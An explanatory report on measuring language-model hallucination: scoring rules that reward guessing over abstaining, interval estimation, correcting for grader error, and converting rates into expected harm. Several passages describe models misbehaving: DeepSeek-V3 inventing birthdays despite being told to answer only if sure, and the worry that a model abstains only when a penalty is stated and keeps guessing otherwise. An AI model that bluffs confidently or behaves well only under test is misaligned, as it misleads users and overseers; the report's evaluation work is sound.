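Kalai and colleagues think that further tests of hallucination would achieve little by themselves, because a developer who trains a model to abstain may gain on one such test but lose points on many others. They contrast this with overuse of the word "Certainly" at the start of replies, which a single test could help to fix because dropping the word doesn't affect a model's score in mathematics or programming. Abstaining does affect those scores, so they want the mainstream tests to stop penalising it. They also quote Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2025, which observed that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

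The way SimpleQA results are reported supports this view. The benchmark marks abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that the headline result is often accuracy, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3. Marking abstentions separately is of little use if people quote only the number of correct answers.

Changing an existing test can be fairly easy. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adapted GPQA, one of the ten tests in the review, and MedQA, a medical exam, by adding "I don't know" to the usual four options and varying the penalty stated in the prompt. It made a similar change to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ran all three tests on 11 leading models.

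The drawback is that new scores may not be comparable with old ones. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so even a rubric with no penalty can change the result. A leaderboard that adopted open rubrics would probably have to retest its older models, which costs money and may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn them.

Dedicated hallucination tests can also measure things that a rescored exam can't. A mathematics exam that penalises errors shows whether a model can recognise its own mistakes in mathematics, but this may reveal little about whether it invents legal cases. Testing for invented cases requires legal questions, and often a grader that opens the cited sources, as HalluHard's does. A dedicated test can also include questions about things that don't exist, where abstaining is the only right response.

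A dedicated test can also be well known. AA-Omniscience penalises errors and has a public ranking. Its prompt discourages guessing, which is close to an open rubric, but gives no number. Some developers have also adopted penalised scores. Kalai and colleagues take the net score from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

But dedicated tests can reward guessing too. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a library of test code hosted by the UK government, reports an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its F-score is 0.50. If it then guesses on those 40 and gets 12 right, its F-score rises to 0.52, although its wrong answers have gone from 20 to 48. One more guess raises the F-score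 on average whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current score. The F-score can therefore reward a weak model for guessing at very low confidence, which is the opposite of what most users would want.

The two approaches are compatible. If only one were possible, revising the mainstream tests would probably do more to change how developers train models, but deployers would learn more from dedicated tests about the errors their users will see.

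### Objections to open rubrics

People who use an assistant rarely tell it how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and count it as an advantage of tests without a rubric that they are closer to real use. They say such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, but that assessing different harms is difficult. The deployer could partly solve the problem by stating the penalty in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question, which is an option in the preprint. A hospital could then set a high threshold without asking its doctors to do anything.

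No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does much less damage than a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. They argue that an open rubric needs to state a clear penalty, not necessarily the right one. A model that adjusts well to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 can then serve users with different needs. This works as long as testers publish the results for each penalty. Averaging them into one leaderboard score would require a weight for each penalty, and people would disagree about the weights as they do about the penalties.

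A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero, and so would have beaten all four unaided models at penalties of 3 and 9, even though it would be useless as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models were overconfident. That is reasonable, because a user who loses three points for every error and gains one for every right answer would have been better off with no answers than with the ones these models gave. Including a penalty of zero in the test, where the program would come last, would reveal that it is useless, as would publishing coverage next to the score.

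Models may also ignore the rule. In one of the preprint's examples, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* also examined this problem. One of its prompts gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 100 for a wrong one and tells the model to maximise its expected score, so the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The paper calls this a study of "penalty-blind" prompting, after the worry that a model will answer regardless of the penalty. However, if a model ignores the rubric, that is more a reason to distrust the model than to reject the test.

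The most important objection is that good behaviour under a rubric may not carry over to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt states a penalty and go on guessing when it doesn't. The SimpleQA experiment can't rule this out, because Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts given to finished models and did not train a model on open rubrics to see how it behaved afterwards. One sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour greatly. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the rubric included an instruction to guess. Testers can address the objection by asking some questions with a rubric, to see whether the model can control its guessing, and some without, to see what it does when a user hasn't mentioned penalties.

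Marking every response as correct, wrong or abstained also loses information. "I would guess 1911, but check" is more useful than silence and less dangerous than a flat assertion, but the test must give it one of those three marks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and the preprint adds that the scheme ignores how large an error is. They defend three marks as an improvement on two and would like later tests to handle hedged answers.

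Kalai and colleagues have an interest in the outcome. Three of the four declare that they are or were employees of OpenAI, while Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology declares no competing interests. Blaming leaderboards for hallucinations is convenient for a developer, which could penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for anyone else. The proposed scoring also favours GPT-5-mini over an older OpenAI model that guessed more. But anyone can check the proof, the code and questions are public, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's model in every column of the main results. The conflict of interest is a reason to be cautious about how much of the problem the paper attributes to leaderboards, but it doesn't affect whether right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing.

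## How certain is a measured hallucination rate?

A measured hallucination rate is an estimate under any scoring rule. Different questions, another run of the model or a different grader would have produced a different figure. A longer test reduces some of these errors but not others, so testers have to estimate each kind separately.

### Sampling error

Suppose a grader who never makes mistakes finds 20 hallucinations in 200 answers, a rate of 10%. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

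√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for rates near zero, runs from about 7% to 15%. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers. A tester needs about 860 answers to measure a rate near 10% to within two percentage points either way, and about 3,500 to measure it to within one.

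The simple formula fails when the grader finds no hallucinations, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true rate is q, the chance of 300 answers in a row without a hallucination is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The 95% upper limit after 300 such answers is therefore about 1%. After n such answers, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a vendor's product hallucinates on none of 50 trial questions, the trial rules out only rates above about 6%.

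All these calculations treat the test questions as a random sample of some larger set. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 to introduce its document AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A tester can therefore find a significant difference between two models on the test questions but be unable to tell which would do better on similar ones. Deployers usually care about generalized accuracy, since their users won't be asking the benchmark's questions. Neither quantity's interval covers performance on other kinds of questions.

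### Related questions and repeated runs

Asking the same questions repeatedly can add much less information than asking new ones. Suppose a tester collects 200 answers by asking 40 questions five times each. If the model gives the same result every time it gets a given question, the repeats add no information, and the interval for a 10% rate is as wide as it would be with 40 answers, about 4% to 23%.

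Most models vary somewhat between runs, so the truth lies between these extremes. With m answers in each group and a correlation of ρ between the marks within a group, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the variance of the measured hallucination rate is three times what it would be if all the answers were independent. The standard error is then about 1.7 times as large, and the 200 answers give about as much precision as 67 independent ones.

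Answers to several questions about one court case, or to several paraphrases of one question, may be correlated. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within each group. Another method is to resample whole groups many times and measure how much the rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

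Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more certain than it is. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

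*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging many runs on the same questions removes most of the prediction noise but does not reduce the data noise. For a fixed number of answers, a tester who wants to estimate accuracy beyond the test questions will therefore usually learn more from new questions than from repeats, unless good questions are expensive to write.

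NIST gives an example of how the balance between run-to-run and question-to-question variation can differ. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic results, the penguin results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the logic problems, and adding questions would help more with the penguin problems.

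Comparing two models on the same questions calls for a paired analysis, which uses the questions where their results differ. Suppose model A hallucinates on 20 of 200 questions and model B on 32, a difference of six percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the models might be equally good. But suppose both models hallucinated on 18 of the same questions, leaving 2 where only A did and 14 where only B did. A paired analysis of those 16 disagreements gives an interval of about 2 to 10 points. Model B is almost certainly worse on questions of this kind, even though the two models' separate intervals overlap.

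### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The grader in these examples was perfect. A real one has a sensitivity, the share of hallucinations that it catches, and a specificity, the share of sound answers that it clears. Let r be the true hallucination rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The share of answers that the grader flags, f, consists of the hallucinations it catches and the sound answers it flags by mistake:

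f = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If a grader flags 10% of answers, catches 90% of hallucinations and clears 95% of sound answers, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.85, which is about 5.9%. In a test with 1,000 answers, the marks would be roughly as follows:

| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
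| Hallucinations | 53 | 6 | 59 |
| Sound answers | 47 | 894 | 941 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Nearly half of the flagged answers are sound. The grader rarely flags a sound answer, but there are so many sound answers that even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. (They treat "correct" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa.) They show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The grader in the example overstates hallucination rates below one-third and understates those above it, which makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

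Low rates are especially hard to measure. If the same grader had flagged only 4% of answers, the formula would give a negative rate, because a 5% false-alarm rate alone would produce more flags than that. The lowest rate on Vectara's summaries was 3.3%, and nearly all of that could have come from a grader wrongly flagging 3% of sound summaries.

Correcting the estimate also widens the interval, because the tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. If the 10% came from 200 test answers, and the calibration set contained 100 hallucinations and 100 sound answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from zero to about 13%. Even with unlimited test answers, the interval would still be about ten points wide. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most of any extra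 labelling should go to sound answers. Lee and colleagues suggest marking a small pilot set, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the calibration set between the two kinds.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the human marks are right and that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set as in the test. The proportion of hallucinations can differ between the two, so a tester can collect extra hallucinations for calibration. But the grader must be equally good at detecting each model's hallucinations.

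Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two models' answers to the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. He summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks at random.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
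| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large's J of 0.09 is so uncertain that its marks may have been no better than random. The correction divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the test. In the worst case, using one model's calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

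The graders in Fiedler's study probably did not see the answer key, since marking a multiple-choice exam with the key is easy. A benchmark grader that compares a short answer with a reference should do much better, but the study still gives a reason to measure J separately for each model. Fiedler also tested PPI++, a method that takes human marks on some of a model's answers and adjusts the estimate using the grader's marks on the rest. In his simulations it performed better than the correction when J was low or differed between models, but it requires human marks for every model.

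There is little evidence on how often model graders misjudge factual answers. Fiedler cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. An agreement figure, such as the 87.9% for HalluHard's grader, is better than nothing, but testers can't use it in the formula. If 10% of answers are hallucinations, a grader that never flags one agrees with a perfect human marker 90% of the time but has a J of zero.

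### Errors that a longer test does not reduce

If a reference answer is wrong, a true statement can be counted as a hallucination. SimpleQA's estimated error rate of 3% makes little difference to a model that gets 40% of its questions wrong. It matters more for Gemini 3 Pro with the consistency check, where 9% of answers were still marked wrong and up to a third of those could be faults in the test. A model can also get credit for a false answer if it has learned the same mistake as the question-writer.

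Checking a random sample of references gives an estimate of how many are wrong. For Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, independent auditors sampled 10% of the completed tasks to ensure an error rate below 5%. For a 500-question test, however, a 10% sample is only 50 questions. By the rule of three, finding no errors in those 50 would still allow an error rate as high as about 6%.

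Statistical models can help testers find faulty reference answers. NIST's approach estimates each question's difficulty from the results of many language models, and an unexpectedly difficult question may have a faulty reference. Testers should also check some questions that the language models appeared to get right, because correcting only the ones they failed would raise scores and leave some wrong answers marked as correct.

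Leaked questions usually make a model look better than it is. If a benchmark's questions and answers appear in the training data, the model may recall the answers without knowing much else about the subject. A model with web access might also find them during the test. The usual defence is to keep some questions private and compare results on the public and private sets. Scale Labs collects both sets for *MASK* in the same way, so a model that scores much higher on the public set has probably overfitted to it.

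NIST has started a similar programme. It will test models on data their developers can't see, beginning with models that process images as well as text, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme won't produce hallucination rates for ordinary chatbots soon.

A change in the test can look like a change in the model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, recommends numbering each version of a test so that readers can trace a result to the version that produced it. It also recommends recording the model's version, its settings and the provider that ran it. Providers may run the same model in materially different ways, for example by storing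 its weights less precisely to save money. Even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, answers can vary because of how the provider batches requests.

### How far AA-Omniscience's checks go

AA-Omniscience reports more checks than many benchmarks do. Jackson and colleagues scored each model on one pass through the 6,000 questions. To justify this, they ran a sample of models ten times each and found that the standard deviation of each model's net score was below 0.005.

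The reported standard deviation of 0.005 has no stated scale. On the published scale from −100 to 100, changing one answer from wrong to abstained moves the score by about 0.017 points, so a deviation of 0.005 would require almost identical marks in every run. The figure more likely refers to a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it half a point on the published scale. That is still small and supports the decision to run the test once.

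But repeating the same questions measures only prediction noise. Treating the questions as a sample of specialist knowledge gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for GPT-5, calculated from its shares of right and wrong answers. The 95% interval is then about 2.4 points either side. It would be wider if the model tends to get questions from the same source document all right or all wrong.

Jackson and colleagues compared four models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks agreed best with manual grading. They don't report its sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the results for its errors. They also don't report whether it grades Google's models as accurately as other developers' models.

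Some of the grader's mistakes may come from its instructions. In one example, the grader should accept "100.2 million" when the reference is "100 million". In another, it should mark "28.1 million" as partially correct when the reference is 28, because the answer is more detailed than necessary. The choice between correct and partially correct affects accuracy, the net score and the non-correct rate, but not the number of wrong answers.

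When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign that they had generally benefited from seeing them.

This agreement is good evidence that the public set is representative, but weaker evidence against leakage. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues chose the public questions so that results on them would match those on the full set, so the close agreement is partly a result of how they were chosen. The same applies to version 1.1 if Artificial Analysis chose its public questions that way. The comparison also dates from the launch, when developers would have had little time to train on the public questions, and an average over 86 models could hide a single model that had been trained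 on them. Repeating the comparison in a year would be more informative.

Jackson and colleagues warn against using the original public set to evaluate individual topics. It had 600 questions on 42 topics, or about 14 per topic. Seven wrong answers out of 14 would give a confidence interval of 27% to 73% for the error rate.

### What current guidance recommends

NIST has published two documents on the subject in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January and invited comments until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for developers, deployers and outside testers to use when choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

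AI 800-3 recommends that testers state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they depend on more assumptions about the data, which testers have to check.

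The International Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and is the most directly usable of these documents for a small testing team. It recommends:

- reporting standard errors or intervals with every result;
- running several trials per question, as the budget allows;
- using a power analysis, a calculation of how many questions are necessary to detect a difference of a given size;
- checking a model grader against human marks on a representative sample;
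- keeping full logs of the answers and the grader's judgements.

It concentrates on tests of capability and does not cover how to interpret results. A team measuring hallucinations would therefore still need Lee and colleagues' formula, or something like it, to calculate a corrected rate from the grader check.

### Ranking by interval

Leaderboards usually sort models by score, which implies that every difference is real. Scale Labs instead gives each model a rank of 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better, meaning that the bottom of their 95% interval is above the top of this model's interval. For hallucination rates, where lower is better, the comparison runs the other way. Here are models A and B from the earlier example with a third model, C:

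| Model | Hallucinations in 200 answers | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 7% to 15% | 1 |
| B | 32 | 12% to 22% | 1 |
| C | 50 | 20% to 31% | 2 |

A and B share first place because their intervals overlap. C ranks second because A is clearly better, even though C's interval overlaps B's.

On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the same rule would probably rank Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46) joint second. With 3,000 questions, the interval around each score extends roughly two to three points in either direction.

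Ranking by interval keeps readers from making too much of small differences, but it can miss real ones. A and B tie in the table, although the paired comparison found a clear difference between them. *Measuring all the noises* points out that one error bar per model generally can't resolve every comparison on a leaderboard. A publisher could keep the ranking on the front page and provide the paired differences, with their intervals, for readers choosing between two models.

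### The minimum a report should state

Taken together, the sources of error suggest that a published hallucination rate should come with at least:

- the definition of a hallucination and the denominator of the rate;
- the number of questions, how they were chosen, any groups of related ones and the number of runs;
- the counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers, and a 95% interval that allows for the grouping;
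- the paired difference and its interval, if the report compares models;
- the grader's identity, its sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the number of human-marked answers behind them;
- the estimated share of wrong reference answers;
- which questions are public, and since when;
- the versions of the test, the model and the grader, with the settings and the date.

For the example in this section, the main result might read: "The grader flagged 20 of 200 answers (10%). After correction for grader error, the estimated hallucination rate is 5.9% of answers (95% interval 0% to 13%)."

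## How does a hallucination rate become a measure of risk?

Even an accurate hallucination rate counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one error each. To decide whether a system is safe enough to use, a deployer also needs to know how much harm each kind of error could do, and how many errors someone will catch before anyone relies on them. For one kind of error,

risk = frequency × severity × (1 − share caught)

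where severity is a weight that expresses the harm an uncaught error would do. The total risk is the sum over all kinds of error.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems each summarise 10,000 documents. A minor error has a weight of 1 and a serious one a weight of 50. System A makes minor errors in 3% of its summaries and serious errors in 0.2%. For system B, the figures are 5% and 0.05%.

| | System A | System B |
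|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 300 | 500 |
| Serious errors | 20 | 5 |
| Expected harm without review | 300 + 20 × 50 = 1,300 | 500 + 5 × 50 = 750 |
| Expected harm if reviewers catch 80% of serious errors | 300 + 4 × 50 = 500 | 500 + 1 × 50 = 550 |

A has the lower hallucination rate but the higher expected harm. After review, B has the higher expected harm, because review removes most of the serious errors that made A worse and leaves B with more minor errors than A.

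This reversal depends on which errors reviewers catch. If they caught 80% of both kinds of error, the totals would be 260 for A and 150 for B, so B would still be better. If they caught only serious errors, they would have to catch more than about 73% of them for A to be better. A deployer who assumed that reviewers caught 80% of serious errors when they actually caught 60% would therefore choose the wrong system. Deployers can measure this share by planting known errors in real summaries and counting how many the reviewers find.

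Serious errors are also the hardest to count, because they are rare. A trial of 1,000 of B's summaries would probably contain none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 serious errors in 10,000 summaries. Those errors alone would cause 1,500 points of harm, more than A's total.

### How doctors grade errors

Evidence on severity is scarce, even in medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

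The most detailed evidence comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors, using 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They also looked for omissions, meaning relevant statements in the transcript that the note left out. An error was "major" if it could, if left uncorrected, change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

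| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were far more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors as hallucinations did, so a risk assessment that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

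The 1.47% rate is an average over good and bad set-ups. One set-up, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, 25 of them major. One of the best set-ups produced only one major hallucination in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells software for this task, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Asgari and colleagues then rated the consequences of major errors on a five-level scale adapted from the assessment of medical devices, from "minor", such as brief inconvenience to one patient, to "catastrophic", such as the deaths of several patients. They combined this with a five-level scale of likelihood, whose lowest level covers everything below 1%. That level is too broad for software in wide use, because it would include the serious errors of both System A and System B, although A makes four times as many.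 A sample of 25 notes also cannot show that an error is this rare, since finding none would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 11%.

Average severity can also hide serious errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covered 100 emergency visits, errors had a low potential for harm on average. However, *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted notes in which 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The expected-harm formula avoids this problem only if it weights the worst errors heavily enough.

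A deployer also needs to compare the system with the people who would otherwise do the work. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoning patients from DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians, with 256 records from each. Eight of the DeepSeek records were high-harm, compared with five from ChatGPT and two from physicians. The study reports this difference as statistically significant, but an ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives a P value of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

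### Scoring medical advice by its wording

Having doctors grade every error is expensive. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a cheap automatic alternative for medical advice. Software searches each response for phrases in six categories: treatment instructions, warnings against a drug or action, doses, urgency, high-risk medicines and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The score is

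(sum of the weights of the phrases found) / (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

The denominator prevents responses from scoring highly just because they are long. A separate measure compares the meaning of the response with that of the question to find risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

Doshi tried this on 200 invented patient questions and three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old family of small models. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its responses and urgent advice in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle-sized one. Scores also rose substantially when the prompt invited advice on managing the condition. A test that uses only neutral questions could therefore miss much of a model's riskiest behaviour.

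The "Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score" is best understood as a measure of how readily a model gives advice that people could act on. It does not detect hallucinations, as Doshi acknowledges. In one test question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait it out at home. "Go to the emergency room" is good advice but would raise the score, while a false reassurance in words missing from the score's list would score zero. A deployer could use the score to choose which responses doctors should check first, but not to estimate severity. Readers should also check the paper's references, which attribute Asgari and colleagues' study to other researchers and give a different journal and year.

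### Legal tests in which one hallucination voids the work

Some legal tests use a blunter severity scale, treating a whole piece of work as worthless if it contains one serious hallucination. Harvey, a legal AI company, created a benchmark in which models draft documents such as reports on a takeover. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task with 57 criteria, all of which a model must meet to get any credit.

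Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies the same rule to 120 private tasks and adds a check for hallucinations. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and "minor" if it is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, while minor ones cost nothing. Three of the results show how this works:

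| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other model listed but scored less than half as much as the leader, which is the kind of result the hallucination check is meant to produce. However, it scored almost the same as GPT-6 Astra despite making roughly fifty times as many material hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra lost most of its marks by failing criteria, and a task can't score below zero, however many hallucinations it contains. A law firm worried about misleading statements would learn more from the hallucination count than from the headline score.

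The rule that every criterion must pass keeps scores low even without a hallucination check. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) also tests models on private Harvey tasks and describes no such check. Its leading model passed 96.3% of the criteria but only 27.1% of the tasks. (The two benchmarks' scores are not comparable.)

The risk from a legal error can also depend on how hard the error is to spot. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* suggests that citing a real source that does not support the claim may be worse than inventing a case. In the risk formula, the two errors might have the same severity, but reviewers would probably catch fewer of the misused sources because those sources exist.

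### Choosing a threshold to limit expected loss

A deployer can use severity weights to decide how confident the system must be before it releases an answer. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for keeping the expected loss below a limit the user chooses. The method works with any confidence score, but the system will withhold more answers if the score is unreliable.

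The deployer first collects a calibration sample of n cases like those the system will handle, and grades the system's output for each. The loss for a case is the severity weight of its error if the system releases the output. It is zero if the output is sound or the system withholds it. Let B be the largest possible loss for one case and α the limit on expected loss. The deployer then chooses the lowest threshold for which

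(total loss in the sample + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B allows for the next case having the largest possible loss. If the sample and the next case come from the same source in random order, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss is therefore at most the left-hand side, which is at most α.

Suppose a deployer grades 4,999 summaries from a system with A's error rates, using the same weights as before, and sets a limit of 0.05 points of harm per summary. B is 50. The results might be:

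| Confidence threshold | Summaries released | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total loss | (Loss + 50) / 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,999 | 150 | 10 | 650 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 4,400 | 110 | 5 | 360 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 3,600 | 70 | 2 | 170 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.014 |

The deployer would choose 0.7, the lowest of these thresholds that meets the limit. The system would then withhold 28% of its summaries.

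Heavier weights require larger samples. With a maximum loss of 50 and a limit of 0.05, the deployer needs at least 999 cases, even if none of them contains an error. With a maximum loss of 1, it would need only 19.

Some systems remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes how such methods split a response into claims, score each one and delete those with low confidence. Deleting a true claim is an omission, and omissions caused most of the major errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes. If the loss includes omissions, it can rise as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can then exceed the limit by a wide margin. Their correction replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one, but it is useful only if the loss hardly ever rises.

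### Why the guarantee is only an average

The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so it does not apply to each answer or even to each deployment. An unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold that is too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 0.3 in a question-answering experiment. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 0.2996 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

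An average can also hide a group for whom the system is dangerous. If 10% of summaries concern children and have an expected loss of 0.32, while the rest have an expected loss of 0.02, the overall expected loss is 0.05. The deployer would meet its limit even though the expected loss for children was sixteen times that for everyone else. Calibrating separately for children would solve this, provided the deployer could grade enough of their cases.

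Withheld answers count as zero in the average, so the expected loss among released answers can exceed the limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies methods that limit the error rate among released answers, with at least 90% confidence that the calibration has succeeded. If the system's overall error rate μ is above the limit, it must withhold at least

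(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. For example, a system that is wrong 24% of the time, with a limit of 10%, has to withhold at least 15.6%. Even a perfect confidence score could do no better, because of every 100 answers it would have to remove 15.6 wrong ones to leave 8.4 wrong out of 84.4. Real scores also remove correct answers. With limits below 20%, the most successful method could certify only 80 of the 716 combinations that Kotte tested.

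Every version of the guarantee fails if the deployed questions differ enough from the calibration sample. A hospital might calibrate on routine appointments and then use the system in its emergency department, where conversations are more chaotic and more of the errors are serious. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's own error rate exceeded the limit. The system still exceeded the limit in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold as it receives feedback also failed in those 14, although it did much better when the questions changed gradually. Kotte is an independent researcher working alone and tested open-weight models of modest size, but the problem follows from the mathematics and would affect stronger models too.

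If only the mix of questions has changed, a deployer who knows by how much can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. Deployers will rarely know this exactly, so regularly grading a fresh sample of answers is a more practical safeguard. It would also reveal changes in the model itself.

### Who sets the weights?

So far, the people who build the tests have mostly set the severity weights. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), annotators gave each question about an image a risk level from 1 to 5, which served as its weight. The riskiest questions therefore count five times as much as the safest, compared with 50 times in the example of systems A and B. Artificial Analysis gives minor hallucinations no weight in its legal test and gives every wrong answer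 the same weight in its AA-Omniscience net score.

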